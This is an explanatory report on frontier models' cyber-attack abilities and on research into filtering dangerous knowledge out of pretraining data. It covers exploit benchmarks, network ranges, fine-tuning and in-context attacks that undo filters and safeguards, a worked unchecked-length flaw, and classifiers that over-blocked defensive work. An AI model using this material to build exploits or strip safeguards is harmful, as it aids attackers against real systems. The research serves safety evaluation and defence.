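Anthropic avoided training either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 on cyber tasks, so the rise in cyber ability between them must have another source. The company attributes it to the model becoming more capable in general. Opus 5 also more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on Frontier-Bench, a test Anthropic uses to highlight the model's software engineering, so its general ability certainly improved a lot.

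A general improvement in a model can have a disproportionately large effect on its ability to produce exploits, because small gains at each step multiply, as in the earlier calculation for a 32-step task. On ExploitBench, the average number of intermediate results nearly doubled, while the number of complete exploits rose from 2 to 99. A developer who sees a modest improvement in coding can therefore be surprised by the change in what the model can attack.

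Newer pretraining text is another possible source. Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, while Opus 4.8's must end earlier because that model came out on 28 May. By May, Mozilla had patched the Firefox flaws, and Anthropic had published a long account of how Mythos Preview built its exploits. Opus 5 may have trained on more text about these flaws, or about similar techniques, than Opus 4.8 did. The share of OSS-Fuzz targets on which the model scored still doubled, and recall is a less likely explanation there because the maintainers had not fixed the flaws in those programs.

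Opus 5 could also have learned security skills from the output of other models. Anthropic lists synthetic data generated by other models among Opus 5's training sources, and *Cyber-Zero* shows that a model can learn to solve security challenges from another model's transcripts. There is no evidence that this happened with Opus 5, but a transcript of a model debugging a crash might teach something useful for security without anyone labelling it a cyber task.

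Anthropic hasn't published a definition of "cyber task", and there is no obvious place to draw the line. An exercise in building an exploit clearly counts, but one in finding out why a program crashes on a malformed file might not, even though the first half of the work is the same. When Anthropic decided to let all users of Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities, it explained that identifying bugs is a core part of developing software securely. A company that trains a model to be an excellent programmer will therefore find it hard to leave out bug-finding.

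### The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic interprets the results as showing that Opus 5 comes close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but remains substantially behind at exploiting them. The strongest support comes from OSS-Fuzz, where the two models scored on almost the same share of targets, but Mythos 5 reached the top score on 13 and Opus 5 on four. Both counts are small, given that there were about 830 targets.

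The Firefox results show the gap in exploitation more clearly. Among attempts that achieved at least partial success, 13% of Opus 4.8's were full exploits, compared with 60% of Opus 5's and 98% of Mythos 5's. Anthropic also cites the similar rates of partial success as evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities. But the test is weak evidence of that skill, because the model receives the crashes at the start, and gaining control of a register is already a step towards exploiting one.

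Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for security, yet the model produced full Firefox exploits in 70.8% of attempts and reached the top score on 12 OSS-Fuzz targets, well ahead of Opus 5 on both. This makes it doubtful that avoiding cyber tasks in training held back Opus 5's ability to exploit flaws. Unless Mythos Preview had incidental practice that made the difference, a model can evidently become very good at exploitation without targeted training.

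Model size may explain more of the gap. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which suggests that it is smaller, though prices also reflect business decisions. *Behold Mythos!*, a summary of the release on DeepLearning.AI's site, lists Mythos 5's parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. The models may differ in so many ways that the gap can't be attributed to any one difference.

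Results from another test, ExploitGym, suggest that Opus 5 falls behind Mythos 5 mainly on long tasks. Each task gives a model one of 869 known vulnerabilities and an input that triggers it, and the model must build a working exploit. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 when each had two hours per task but fell behind when they had six. Mythos 5 may therefore make better use of extra time, which would matter most for exploits that take many attempts. However, each model judges whether its own exploits used the intended flaw, so differences in scores could partly reflect how strictly each one judges.

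### A different result on networks

The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 and, unlike Anthropic, found it similar overall to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. The institute used three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model starts with some access and has to reach a set goal, such as stealing data or disrupting equipment.

On a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", Opus 5 reached the goal in 8 of 10 attempts, about as often as the two Mythos models. A newer simulation, "Doing Life", is similar but adds basic defences such as anti-virus software on every machine. No model has completed it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 in its best attempt, one step further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. The third simulation is of an industrial control system. Only Mythos Preview has completed it, in 3 of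 10 attempts, although Opus 5 got further on average than Mythos 5.

The institute judged from these results that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has access. It also noted that the ranges have no active defenders and that the model doesn't have to choose its target or find its own way in.

Both readings could be correct, because the tests measure different skills. The institute builds its ranges around common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker there has to notice many ordinary mistakes and use them in the right order, keeping track of what each one has made possible. ExploitBench and the Firefox test require a much rarer skill, turning a single memory error into control of a well-defended program. A model could lag on those two tests and still be excellent at attacking the institute's ranges.

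The results from CyScenarioBench don't fit this explanation. It also simulates attacks on networks, but Opus 5 completed 33.7% of its challenges and Mythos 5 completed 47.0%. Its scenarios are new and include monitoring that responds to the attacker, which may make them harder in ways that favour the stronger model. Anthropic used only nine challenges, and the institute reports ten attempts per range, so chance could also explain some of the disagreement between their results.

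The institute's result probably matters more than the gap in exploitation for judging how dangerous Opus 5 is. Many real intrusions depend on old software and stolen passwords, which a model can use without writing a new browser exploit.

### Later models, and the text that stayed in

Anthropic has since replaced all three models. In September 2026 it released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, two configurations of what it called its most capable model so far. It released Opus 5.5 the same month. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes Opus 5.5's training only as pretraining on large, diverse datasets followed by substantial post-training. It doesn't say there whether it continued to avoid cyber tasks, so the comparison can't yet include Opus 5.5.

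Leaving cyber tasks out of training also does not remove security material from the pretraining text. Anthropic reports that it cleaned and classified the training data for Opus 5, but it does not report removing any such material. As far as outsiders can tell, the model trained on the usual advisories, patches, research posts and CTF write-ups. It then practised programming and other long tasks in post-training, which could have taught it to apply what it learned from that text.

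The results show that a model can improve greatly at attacking software without targeted practice, but not how well it would do without the security text in its pretraining data. A model trained without any explanation of memory errors might still work some of them out from ordinary code and crashes, or it might program well but rarely try giving a program a false length for its input. To find out, researchers have to train otherwise identical models with and without the security text.

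## How pretraining data is filtered and what filtering has achieved

Since 2025, researchers have published three detailed experiments comparing models trained with and without a particular body of text. One removed text about weapons of mass destruction, another removed biology text that might help someone make a biological weapon, and the third removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. None tested the removal of security text. A developer could use the same methods there, but the results might not hold for security text.

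### The steps of a filter

A developer first defines the forget set precisely enough for people or software to sort documents by it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe how a team at Anthropic wrote rules for what counts as harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead targeted the knowledge tested by the biology part of WMDP, an existing public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to dangerous work but harmless in themselves. They acknowledge that developers of real products would have to set the definition themselves, and that this usually leaves grey areas for people to exploit.

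The developer then trains the classifier on documents that someone has already labelled. O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 scientific papers that WMDP's makers had marked as containing the target knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology. A classifier trained only on papers might not recognise the same knowledge in a lecture or a news story, so the team had a language model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. They also had a larger model label about 75,000 web pages. WMDP also comes with documents on hacking, which the team used as examples of harmless text, so their filter learned to keep them.

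Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they generated their own. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote the harmful examples by answering dangerous questions, and the ordinary version wrote the harmless ones by answering school and university science questions.

Classifiers differ enormously in cost. Looking up words in a list takes almost no computation, a small language model takes more, and a large model that reads every document would be too expensive for a whole corpus. Researchers compare classifiers by precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged documents that really belong to the forget set, and recall is the share of the forget set that the classifier flags. The F1 score combines them:

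F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Chen and colleagues measured F1 scores on their generated documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the rules in its prompt, scored 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. They ran the smaller model over the corpus.

A classifier gives each document a score between 0 and 1, and the developer removes everything above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the forget set but also removes more harmless text. In the last stage of pretraining in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, a threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02% of documents, while a threshold of 0.0105 removed 4.96%.

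After removing the documents, the developer has to train a new model from scratch. Researchers train the filtered and unfiltered models on the same amount of text, since a model trained on less might do worse for that reason alone. Chen and colleagues drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool, and O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on some documents twice. Training is by far the most expensive step. Each model in *Deep Ignorance* took about five days on 128 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a computing contract worth $476,000 covered all the pretraining runs. A developer who finds that the filtering threshold was wrong has to pay for the training again.

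Finally, the developer measures what the new model knows about the forget set and the retain set. A low score on the forget set can be misleading, because the model may have the knowledge but fail to show it, or may lack the knowledge but pick it up from a little extra training or from the prompt.

### Why a good classifier can remove mostly harmless text

Suppose a corpus contains a billion documents, and 0.1% of them, or one million, are about attacking software. A classifier with 95% recall flags 950,000 of these and leaves 50,000 in the corpus. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999 million harmless documents, it removes another 9.99 million. Its precision is then

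950,000 / (950,000 + 9,990,000) ≈ 9%.

The classifier correctly keeps 99% of harmless documents, yet about ten in eleven of the documents it removes are harmless, because harmless documents far outnumber offensive ones. On a test set where half the documents are offensive, its precision, the share of removed documents that are offensive, would be 99%. A high score on a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to a filter's precision on a real corpus.

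A second stage can rescue most of the harmless documents. The first classifier flagged about 1% of the corpus, so the developer can afford to have a slower and better model read all of it. Suppose this model recognises 95% of the offensive documents it reads and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. (Its error rate on harmless documents is higher than the first classifier's because these are the difficult cases.)

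| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive documents removed | 950,000 | 902,500 |
| Harmless documents removed | 9,990,000 | 499,500 |
| Offensive documents left in | 50,000 | 97,500 |
| Precision | 9% | 64% |

The second stage restores about 9.5 million harmless documents but nearly doubles the number of offensive ones that remain. It can't catch offensive documents that the first stage missed, so developers usually set the first stage to flag too much and rely on the second to put harmless text back.

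The effect of the 50,000 remaining documents depends on what they are about. In the earlier example of three pages about an obscure exploit and 5,000 about a common class of flaw, a filter with 95% recall has an 86% chance of catching all three pages about the exploit, if its errors are independent. It would miss about 250 of the 5,000 pages about the class, leaving one every 95 billion tokens. That interval is near the low end of how long Chang and colleagues estimated a model takes to forget a fact, so the model might still learn something about the class.

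### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models they call medium-sized, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They tested both on four-choice questions from WMDP, where random guessing scores 25%. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered model 30.8%.

That is a drop of only 2.9 percentage points, but the team reports it as a 33% cut because it counts only what a model scores above guessing. The share of the ability that remains is

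(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 67%.

This is a fair way to measure the change, because answers a model could get by chance don't show knowledge. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so small errors have a large effect on the result. The team gives a margin of 0.4 points on each score. If both scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the cut could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%.

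The filtered model did about as well as the unfiltered one on prose, code, general knowledge and ordinary chemistry and biology. Results in mathematics were less consistent and varied with the filter's threshold. Chemistry and biology were the subjects most at risk, and filters that were too aggressive did reduce performance in them.

The team also tried a two-stage filter, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet joined the small classifier. The resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained without filtering, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored higher than the small classifier on the test documents. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the generated documents used to test the classifiers. They also think that what counts as harmful text may be easier to learn from examples than to describe in a prompt. A third version, which added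 a list of names associated with weapons, did no better overall than the small classifier alone.

The study shows that a filter can lower a model's score on dangerous questions without obviously harming its other abilities, but two-thirds of the measured ability remained. Chen and colleagues did not test how much of the lost ability fine-tuning or information in the prompt would restore, and left that to later work.

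### *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, covered both of those questions. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with a higher share of scientific text and practice questions.

Their filter starts with a word list. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, extract technical terms from the target papers and then check whether each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in target papers rather than general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of them. On a test set, it caught 98% of target documents, but its precision was only 44% to 58%, depending on which harmless documents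 the team included. The list is broad and includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

The strong filter removes every document the word list flags, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in the final stage. The weak filter works the same way in the main stage, but in the final stage a classifier checks the flagged documents and restores about half of them. Even the most computationally demanding version, which uses the classifier in both stages, added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

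The word list almost certainly removed a lot of harmless text. One version of the filter used the classifier in both stages, with a threshold of 0.5, and removed only 0.94% of documents in the main stage. If the classifier was roughly right, about eight in nine of the documents that the strong filter removed in that stage were harmless, much as in the invented case above.

The original test was flawed because a model could score 46% by always picking the longest answer. The team therefore removed 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly when shown only the answer choices. They also made a second version of the test, in which the model never sees the four answers together. Software measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and counts the most likely one as its choice. Random guessing would score 25% on either version.

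| | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

By Chen and colleagues' formula, the strong filter removed 42% of the ability when it was measured by multiple choice and all of it when the answers were scored separately. The remaining multiple-choice score may come partly from test-taking tricks that the repairs missed. Unfamiliarity with the format is less likely to be the only reason the filtered models did badly. Extra practice on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents about other subjects raised the scores of both an unfiltered and a filtered model by about two points, so the gap stayed the same.

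General ability hardly changed, even though the strong filter removed about a twelfth of all documents. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the work, concludes that developers should worry more about removing too little than too much. That seems reasonable for this target, but the general tests cover everyday reasoning and school subjects, and none measures whether a model can still do advanced work in virology.

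The team also tried to strengthen the effect of filtering by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the target papers with errors and mixing the results into the last stage of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that even wrong text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

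### Fine-tuning and open-book tests

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning would restore the missing knowledge. They fine-tuned their models for up to 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of papers from the collection the test is based on. All the scores rose, but the filtered models were still noticeably behind the unfiltered one afterward. The safeguards they tested for comparison, which developers add after pretraining, failed more than ten times sooner. Those safeguards also failed when the team fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia text, which had no effect on the filtered models.

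EleutherAI calls this "resistance" rather than "robustness" because nobody expects a filter to withstand unlimited training on good data. In absolute terms, 305 million tokens is a small amount of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computation needed to reverse the safeguard would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the data would be the real obstacle, since WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. The two claims are compatible because the $100 estimate assumes that an attacker already has suitable text. A filter's protection therefore depends mainly on how hard it is to find the removed text elsewhere.

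Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the same models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that filtering's measured advantage can disappear under different test conditions.

Filtering was much less effective when the prompt contained the missing information. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, each easy to answer with the abstract but hard for a non-expert without it. A filtered model did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. EleutherAI compares this to giving the model a search engine that always finds the right page.

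The filter had removed facts about biology, but the models could still read a scientific abstract and answer a question about it. A safeguard added after pretraining made them worse at using the abstracts. But none of the defences the team tested, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt. O'Brien, one of the study's lead authors, has since written that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and expressed concern that companies treat it as a robust solution.

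This weakness can be useful to a company that runs the model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could filter the knowledge out of the model and keep it in a separate database that only trusted users' sessions can search.

The team also suggests why filtering worked here when other studies had found that filtering toxic text doesn't reliably make models safer. A model needs precise information to answer a question about virology, and only a small share of documents contain it. Being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request requires no particular facts, so a model can do either after learning from almost any text. The researchers did not test this hypothesis directly.

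### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document filter keeps or discards whole documents. Rathi and Radford give the example of an article about indoor farming that mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in one sentence. A developer who wants a model without medical knowledge must either leave that sentence in the corpus or lose the whole article.

A model can learn a skill from many small remnants like this. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that was trained on English documents but picked up basic French because some of them contained the occasional French sentence, such as a quotation. A document filter that removed every such page would discard many pages that are almost entirely in English.

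Rathi and Radford therefore classified individual tokens. They chose medicine as the subject to remove because models small enough for them to train can learn some of it, and biology as the closest subject to keep. To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that people can describe. They picked 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the 600, to cover whole phrases.

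These labels were used to train a classifier that takes much less compute to run and reads the text in both directions. It needs the context on both sides of a word such as "virus" to tell whether the word refers to medicine or computer security. The final classifier had an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages.

Two ways of filtering the flagged tokens were tested. With loss masking, the model still reads the tokens as context, but training ignores how well it predicts them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them, but this leaves gaps in the surrounding sentences.

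They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = *C* / *C*′,

where *C* is the computation spent on the filtered model and *C*′ is the computation with which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. After token removal, in other words, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation.

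The difference in what the models could do was smaller than these figures suggest. Loss improves more slowly as computation grows, so a moderate difference in loss can correspond to a very large ratio of computation. On two sets of medical exam questions, models trained with either kind of filtering scored close to chance, though the token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on one of the sets. The gap was clearer when the models answered health questions in their own words. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the token-filtered models' answers as far less accurate and coherent than the unfiltered model's. For example, one token-filtered model wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Document filtering lowered the grades less.

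Token filtering also did less harm to the knowledge the researchers wanted to keep. They compared both methods on models with 521 million parameters, using thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, the token-filtered models always had lower loss on biology. On the exam questions, the largest token-filtered models did slightly worse on biology but not on the other sciences.

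When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, the first few extra errors weakened the filter sharply, and further errors mattered less. A developer can partly compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold for removing text. This removes almost all of the forget set and much harmless text as well, but a large enough model can learn the harmless material from what is left. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the more aggressive filters also made the models somewhat worse at everything.

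Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning results are less favourable to document filtering than those of *Deep Ignorance*. They measured how much medical text it took to bring their filtered models, and one treated with a well-known unlearning method, back to the unfiltered model's level. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with token removal needed 13 times as much text as the unlearned model, the one with loss masking three times as much, and the document-filtered model only one and a half times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, perhaps because the two studies used different models, subjects and safeguards. Its advantage over later safeguards evidently varies. Rathi and Radford did not test their models with medical information in the prompt.

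The researchers tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows nothing about. After the same refusal training, models trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The researchers think the token-filtered models learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would be enough to refuse a whole subject, but not to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable questions within it.

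### What changes as models grow

Rathi and Radford found that both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models, and two other groups have found the same. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained language models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters that predict amino acids instead of words.

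Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on any specialised subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from other text. A larger model has already learned that, so its further progress depends more on text about the subject itself, which a filter can remove.

Larger filtered models can still know more than smaller ones, even when filtering affects the larger models more. The protein experiment measured how well each model predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models' score rose by 0.196 and the filtered models' score rose by 0.071, about a third as much. On other proteins, both kinds of model improved equally.

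The protein experiment also compared narrow filters with broad ones. In models with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest but raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. The narrowest filter therefore had much more effect per protein removed, although the broadest filter's extra effect grew with model size.

Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost ability at every model size, and it cost less than $80 in computation even at 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become an obstacle for much larger models. They also found that larger models needed more text to recover, as a share of their pretraining data, but Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less. So it is unclear whether filtering will resist fine-tuning better or worse as models grow.

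All of these models are far smaller than the strongest commercial ones. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a few in the prompt. Commercial developers haven't yet published enough to settle this. EleutherAI noted in 2025 that some developers mentioned filtering for safety, but none described their methods, how much data they removed or what effect it had.

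### The one experiment that included security text

The study by Roland and colleagues is the only filtering experiment found for this report that removed any security text. Its main purpose was to test another method, GRAM, using filtering as the baseline. GRAM stores each sensitive subject in a separate part of the network that the developer can switch off.

The researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and general research papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The cybersecurity text consisted of research papers. For each filtered model, they left out at least three of the four subjects. They then measured how much of the unfiltered model's training it would take to reach the filtered model's loss on the missing subjects.

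Filtering left performance on the general text almost unchanged, equivalent by this measure to 99% of the unfiltered model's training. The missing subjects were also harder to learn from a small amount of fine-tuning after filtering than after unlearning. But the results are averaged over the missing subjects, so they don't show whether security was easier or harder to remove than virology.

In another test, the team labelled only half of the training data and treated the rest as general text, so the filter missed about half of what it was meant to remove. The filtered models then predicted the special subjects as well as the unfiltered model did after 85% of its training, while models trained with GRAM predicted them only as well as it did after 60%. Filtering out about half of the targeted text therefore achieved very little.

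Loss on research papers is also a weak measure of the ability to attack software. A model could be bad at predicting the wording of security papers and still be good at finding a missing length check in a program. The general text included code, and its web pages almost certainly contained some unlabelled security text. Anthropic, some of whose researchers took part in the work, acknowledges in a post about it that the tests measured prediction and not performance on real tasks. The company also says it has not applied GRAM to any of its Claude models.

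A developer running the missing experiment would already have a way to sort the documents. Suryanto and colleagues found their security text in FineWeb with a classifier built on ModernBERT, a small language model. O'Brien and colleagues used a larger version of ModernBERT to find biology text. Both teams sorted documents the same way, although the first wanted to train on the flagged pages and the second wanted to discard them.

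No published study appears to have trained a model without the flagged security pages and tested whether it was worse at finding or exploiting flaws. O'Brien has expressed interest in trying this and in whether a filter could remove offensive security knowledge without harming the model's ordinary software engineering skills. O'Brien called the task "plausibly difficult", but had also expected filtering biology to be difficult.

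## Why security knowledge is harder to filter out than biology

Researchers have filtered biology and medicine out of training data with little measured loss in the model's other abilities. Security text is probably harder to remove because so much of it is also programming text. This judgement rests on arguments and indirect measurements, since no published experiment compares the two subjects directly, and at least one security specialist has argued the opposite.

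### The case for leaving it out

Around 2023, Shay Ben Moshe, a LessWrong poster with a background in cybersecurity research, proposed that developers leave offensive security text out of the training data for their strongest models. In *On excluding dangerous information from training*, he argues that this would be easy and cheap.

A developer could fine-tune a small language model to recognise text about offensive cybersecurity, but it would have to cover a lot of material: entries in vulnerability catalogues, classes of vulnerability, exploitation techniques, the defences those techniques must overcome, and hacking tools. Ben Moshe was less sure whether to exclude technical accounts of real incidents and the source code of common targets, such as the part of Linux that handles network traffic. The classifier could miss some documents and still be useful, because models need many examples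 to learn anything.

The post also argues that few legitimate users need this material, and that it is narrow and self-contained enough that a model could go without it and lose little else. Professional testers could train their own narrow models. Developers would then have little reason to keep the text and some reasons to drop it, such as avoiding lawsuits. Ben Moshe didn't expect removing it to eliminate the risks from the next few generations of models, or to do much about superintelligence. The aim was to make misuse harder and give safety research more time.

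Parts of this argument have held up well. Suryanto and colleagues later built a classifier that found nine in ten of the security texts in its test set, so the general topic is easy to detect. The exposure experiments also support the claim that models need many examples to learn something, at least for obscure facts. For a common class of flaw, a filter that misses one page in twenty may still leave enough pages for a model to learn from.

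### The secure-coding objection

One commenter objected that a model without security knowledge would write insecure code. People would put some of that code online without a review by anyone who understands security, and criminals could take over the machines running it. At best, the model would warn users that it lacked security knowledge, but the commenter expected users in a hurry to ignore the warning. Leaving all code out of the training data would at least avoid this problem, because the model then couldn't write programs that only seem to work.

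Ben Moshe replied that writing safe code takes quite different knowledge from breaking it. A programmer has to know the common mistakes and how to avoid them. The compiler and the operating system apply most of the defences against exploits automatically, so the programmer needn't know how those defences work or how attackers get past them. The programmer also doesn't need a list of flaws recently found in other people's products, though such a list is very useful for attacking unpatched machines.

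The reply is persuasive about exploitation techniques, which few programmers ever use, but it gives up part of the original proposal. The post listed classes of vulnerability among the things to exclude, while the reply accepts that information about common vulnerabilities should probably stay, at least for models that complete code. Almost every general-purpose model now writes code, and a model that has learned the common classes can look for them in any program, as Mythos Preview did when it found the unchecked copy in FreeBSD. The narrower filter would mostly remove facts about particular products, which a user can paste back into the prompt, and specialised exploitation techniques.

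Exploitation techniques are the more promising target for filtering. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate abilities, so a filter could in principle weaken a model's ability to exploit flaws while keeping what programmers need to find them, though nobody has published a test of this.

In the same reply, Ben Moshe wondered in passing whether examples of unsafe code might make a model's own code less safe, and there is some evidence on this question. *Aware but Unprepared* (2025) names insecure open-source projects in the training data as one of two main reasons models write insecure code. It cites research in which about 40% of the snippets from a leading commercial model had security flaws, though that was an older model. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) describes a method for making a trained model forget insecure code, and reports that the model kept its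 general ability to write programs.

However, forgetting insecure code is very different from never reading about security. A filter for security text would catch an article explaining why an unchecked length is dangerous, but it would miss most of the programs that contain one, because nobody has labelled the mistake. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that labelling vulnerabilities is slow and takes extensive expertise. A model trained on the filtered text would therefore see about as many unchecked lengths as before, but fewer warnings about them. That should make its code less safe, but this too is only an argument. Ben Moshe suggested measuring the effect with CyberSecEval, a set of tests from Meta that includes one for secure coding, but no one seems to have published such a result for a filtered model.

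### One patch and three readers

The overlap is easiest to see in a single harmless document. Suppose the maintainers of the repeating program publish a patch that adds one line of code to compare a message's stated length with its actual length. They explain it in two sentences: "Reject any request whose stated length is greater than the length of its message. Without this check, the reply could include other data from memory."

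A programmer who reads the patch learns to check lengths that come from outside the program, and why this matters. A defender learns to update older copies of the program and to treat a short message with a very large stated length as a sign of an attack. An attacker learns that older copies will return the contents of their memory to anyone who sends such a message.

All three learn from the same second sentence. If a token filter hides it, the added line still shows what was missing, and a model that is good enough at reading code can work out the consequence. If a document filter removes the whole patch, the model loses an example of a repair, and it learns to fix vulnerabilities from thousands of such examples. Losing them could therefore make a defender's model much worse, though nobody has measured this.

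An explanation of how something works is usually less help in causing harm in biology than in security. A textbook can describe how a virus enters a cell without teaching anyone to grow the virus, so a vaccine researcher's model could keep the first kind of knowledge without the second. For the repeating program, someone who understands the flaw already knows nearly everything needed to attack it. An attacker may still need weeks of specialised work to exploit a more complicated flaw after reading the patch.

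Even people who can see a specific request find it hard to tell attack from defence. For *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), security experts rated requests on several scales, including how much a response would contribute to an attack, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users would ask for it. One request was to search a company's cloud storage for files containing passwords and keys, then delete the audit logs. The experts thought a response would contribute directly to an attack, but that similar actions might come up in a rare audit or incident investigation. A pretraining filter has less information, because it has to judge a page before anyone has made a request.

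Anthropic has published some evidence of this overlap. Its classifiers for Claude Fable 5 blocked searches for vulnerabilities, whereas those for Opus 5 allow such searches in source code. The company sampled real security-related sessions and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, which involved work such as secure coding and patching known flaws. Opus 5's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, so the stricter classifiers had evidently been blocking legitimate defensive work, even though they had access to the actual request. These classifiers act on a finished model, so the result doesn't show how much defensive ability a model would lose if its training data were filtered. But a training filter would also have to separate offensive from defensive material, and it would have less context for doing so.

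The claim that security knowledge is self-contained also depends on what counts as security knowledge. The pages that discuss attacks are a small and recognisable part of the web, but the knowledge they rely on is not. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026) describes analysing suspicious programs as needing everything from operating systems, assembly language and networking to advanced mathematics. A developer can remove the attack pages and still leave nearly all of that knowledge in the corpus.

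### What the remaining text can supply

A model with the underlying knowledge may be able to rediscover a technique even if a developer removed the description of it. Suppose a filter deletes every page about how attackers use unchecked lengths. The model could still learn from the programming language's manual that the copying function copies as many letters as the program tells it to. It could learn from forum threads that a program reading past the end of its data returns garbage or crashes, and from the repeating program's documentation that the visitor supplies the length.

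Anyone who puts these facts together can see that a visitor controls how much of its memory the program returns. Only the idea of doing this on purpose is missing, and a user supplies it by asking for a security review. People have made the same discovery without a guide. In 1988, the Morris worm spread partly by exploiting code that copied input without checking its length, eight years before the best-known public tutorial on using such flaws.

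The argument is weaker for elaborate techniques. Researchers developed the methods for getting past a modern operating system's defences over many years, and each method built on earlier published work. In experiments, models have inferred a hidden fact from scattered evidence, but they had thousands of clean statements pointing to it. A filtered model could plausibly work out the unchecked length by itself, but it is much less certain that it could work out a long exploit against a well-defended browser.

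A commenter on O'Brien's post about *Deep Ignorance* raised the same objection for bombs and biological weapons. General text might still contain scattered pieces of the removed knowledge, and a model would reassemble them with the same reasoning ability that makes it useful. The only sure prevention would be to weaken that ability or remove whole sciences from the training data. The problem isn't unique to security, but it is probably worse there because most of the pieces are programming knowledge, and developers have strong commercial reasons to keep improving their models' programming. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) lists these independent economic reasons among the causes of AI's effect on cyberattacks. Even if Ben Moshe was right that developers have little incentive to keep exploit write-ups, they have good reason to keep the text from which a capable model might reconstruct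 them.

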